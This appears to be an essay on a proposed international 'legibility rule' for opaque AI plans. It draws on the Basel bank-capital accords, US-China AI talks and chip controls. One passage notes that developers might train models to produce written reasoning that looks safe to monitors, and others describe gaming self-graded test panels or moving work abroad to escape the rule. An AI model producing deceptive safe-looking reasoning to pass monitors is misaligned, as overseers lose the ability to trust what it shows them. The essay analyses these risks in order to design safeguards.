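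The reward may also lose value over time. Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Asia Times reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If access to American chips is worth 4 to China today, and Chinese chips reduce that value by a quarter each year, it will be worth 1.7 after three years, which is no longer enough.

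The bigger difference from 1987 is that the United States, which has the most control over the chip supply, has little interest in a rule. Countries that supply equipment to chipmakers, such as the Netherlands and Japan, could in theory pressure Washington, but there is no sign that they intend to. Members of Congress want to compel those countries to follow American restrictions more closely.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

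The US and Chinese governments talked about AI repeatedly in 2026. Their talks earlier in the year ended with nothing signed, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The September summit in Washington began with Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). That summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state agency's account, lists the same two results. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count.

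Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". This is the closest official language to a legibility rule. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the day the new chip restrictions took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

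Even a fully enforced version of the Shenzhen understanding would fall well short of a legibility rule. It would let an officer approve an AI system's plan without understanding it, because the officer is still involved in the decision. A legibility rule would not allow this. Some involvement is still better than none, because a person who has to approve a plan can at least ask for an explanation.

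The talks look more like the slow work in Basel in 1984 than the Anglo-American deal of 1987. The American and Chinese leaders have a forum and a stated concern but no formula or deadline, although they expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding. He may be right, but an understanding that requires neither side to give anything up is weak evidence that they would accept one that does.

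### How developers would get around the rule

If a legibility rule came into force, developers would learn what panels accept and get better at writing explanations that pass, whether or not their engineers understood more. Banks' default estimates similarly became less accurate once required capital depended on them. Korbak and colleagues see a similar danger in publishing models' written reasoning. Users could spot problems, but companies might then train models to produce reasoning that looks safe. A sensible rule would therefore keep the text that monitors read out of training and frequently change the planted flaws and the examiners.

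Developers would also move work to where the rule did not apply, as banks moved loans into conduits. This has already happened with chips: export controls covered physical sales, so Chinese companies rented computing power in Southeast Asia instead. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a supplier of such computing power, is also under investigation for suspected diversion of the chips themselves. Under a legibility rule, a company might run the planning system abroad, or treat one large plan as many small ones that each fall below the testing threshold.

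Developers who grade themselves pose the greatest risk, as banks with internal models did. Suppose the grid engineers only partly understand the plan and catch each planted flaw 70% of the time. They have a 15% chance of rejecting at least nine of the ten flawed sections. If the developer can quietly try five such panels and report only the best result, the chance that at least one reaches that mark is 55%, even if no panel cheats. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the panel and recording every attempt. These rules are much easier to set at the start than to add once companies have built their business around their own tests.

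A crude backstop would limit the damage if the test failed. It should apply regardless of the explanation, just as the leverage ratio applies regardless of risk weights. For the grid, the rule might be that no AI plan could change the supply of more than 5% of customers in a day, and that operators must be able to undo each step within an hour. If a persuasive explanation misled the panel, the first mistake would affect at most 500,000 people instead of 10 million. But a change to the whole grid would take at least 20 days, even if everyone understood it perfectly. Developers might also make the most drastic changes allowed each day. And the limit wouldn't protect against a single step that no one can undo.

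### The case that rivals could agree

The best reason for optimism is that a country that acts on opaque plans bears much of the risk itself. If the grid plan fails, the blackout hits the country that adopted it. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes a broader version of this argument about AI safety rules. He rejects the belief that a country should give up oversight to win the AI race, which he calls the Regulation Sacrifice. He argues that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and machine-made disinformation in the near term, later spreads the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually encourages governments and companies to deploy systems that nobody can control.

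If Abiri is right and safety is worth 6, not 3, to the country that adopts the rule, it outweighs business worth 5. Each country then gains by being strict on its own, and the accord only makes the choice easier. He also thinks racing brings little benefit because leads do not last. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If being lax brings in 5 for one year and nothing afterwards, it earns 5 over ten years, while safety worth 3 a year adds up to 30.

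Abiri's argument about harm is stronger than his argument about leads. China narrowed the gap while it was racing too, so the figures are weak evidence about whether a country could catch up while turning down useful plans. He also claims that good regulation often helps innovation, partly by analogy with environmental standards. That may be true of rules that reduce uncertainty, but a legibility rule forbids some plans that would have worked.

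A shared limit on opaque AI plans would have some natural supporters. A grid company has its own reasons to refuse a plan its engineers can't follow, because it has to repair the grid when something breaks. Bank shareholders, by contrast, often gained from the leverage that regulators wanted to limit. If enough customers insisted on plans they could understand, developers would have to supply them even without the rule, and a common test would mainly save each customer from inventing its own.

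### The case that AI is different

A state that gets ahead in AI might be able to stop its rivals from ever catching up, whereas a bank that gets ahead takes some of its rivals' customers. Suppose each year outside the rule brings a 5% chance of a permanent advantage worth 100. This adds 5 to the yearly value of staying out. In the two-country table, the outsider had to lose more than 2 from being excluded from a market before it would join. Now that loss has to be more than 7, and few threats are large enough to cause it.

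The chance doesn't have to be real, as long as governments believe in it. Abiri's evidence that leads fade quickly is a partial answer, but a government could reply that a lead of a few months would be enough if AI were speeding up AI research. The same fear gives each government a reason to want its rival under a rule. But each would need a way to check that its rival was complying, and bank supervisors never needed to inspect anything so secret.

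Military use makes checking even harder. Governments wrote the Basel rules for private banks and exempted their own bonds, but with AI, the government may itself be the customer for an opaque plan. No general staff will show its plans to five engineers chosen by a foreign regulator, or even reveal that the plans exist. A war may also leave no time for a test. If a system can respond to an attack in seconds, a rule that gives people ten days, or even ten minutes, for the test would effectively ban using it.

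A legibility test negotiated as slowly as the Basel accord would be out of date before it applied, unless the AI accord fixed only the principle and let a standing body change the details. The Basel accord took two and a half years to agree after the first American draft, and more than four more to apply in full. The researchers who measured legibility in early 2026 mostly used models that were already well behind the best.

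A limit on opaque plans would also mean giving up real gains, such as the money saved by a better grid, whereas the cost of a capital rule is partly a lost subsidy. This objection mostly disappears if translators can make nearly all good plans legible. But if the best plans are good because they rely on more detail than any person can take in, the cost of the limit will grow as AI systems improve, and so will the reward for leaving the accord.

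These objections are much weaker for power grids than for weapons, which suggests starting with civilian uses and exempting the armed forces. Governments would agree to that more readily. But developers sell the same models to civilian and military customers, and an army that wanted opaque plans would keep paying developers to make their models better at producing them.
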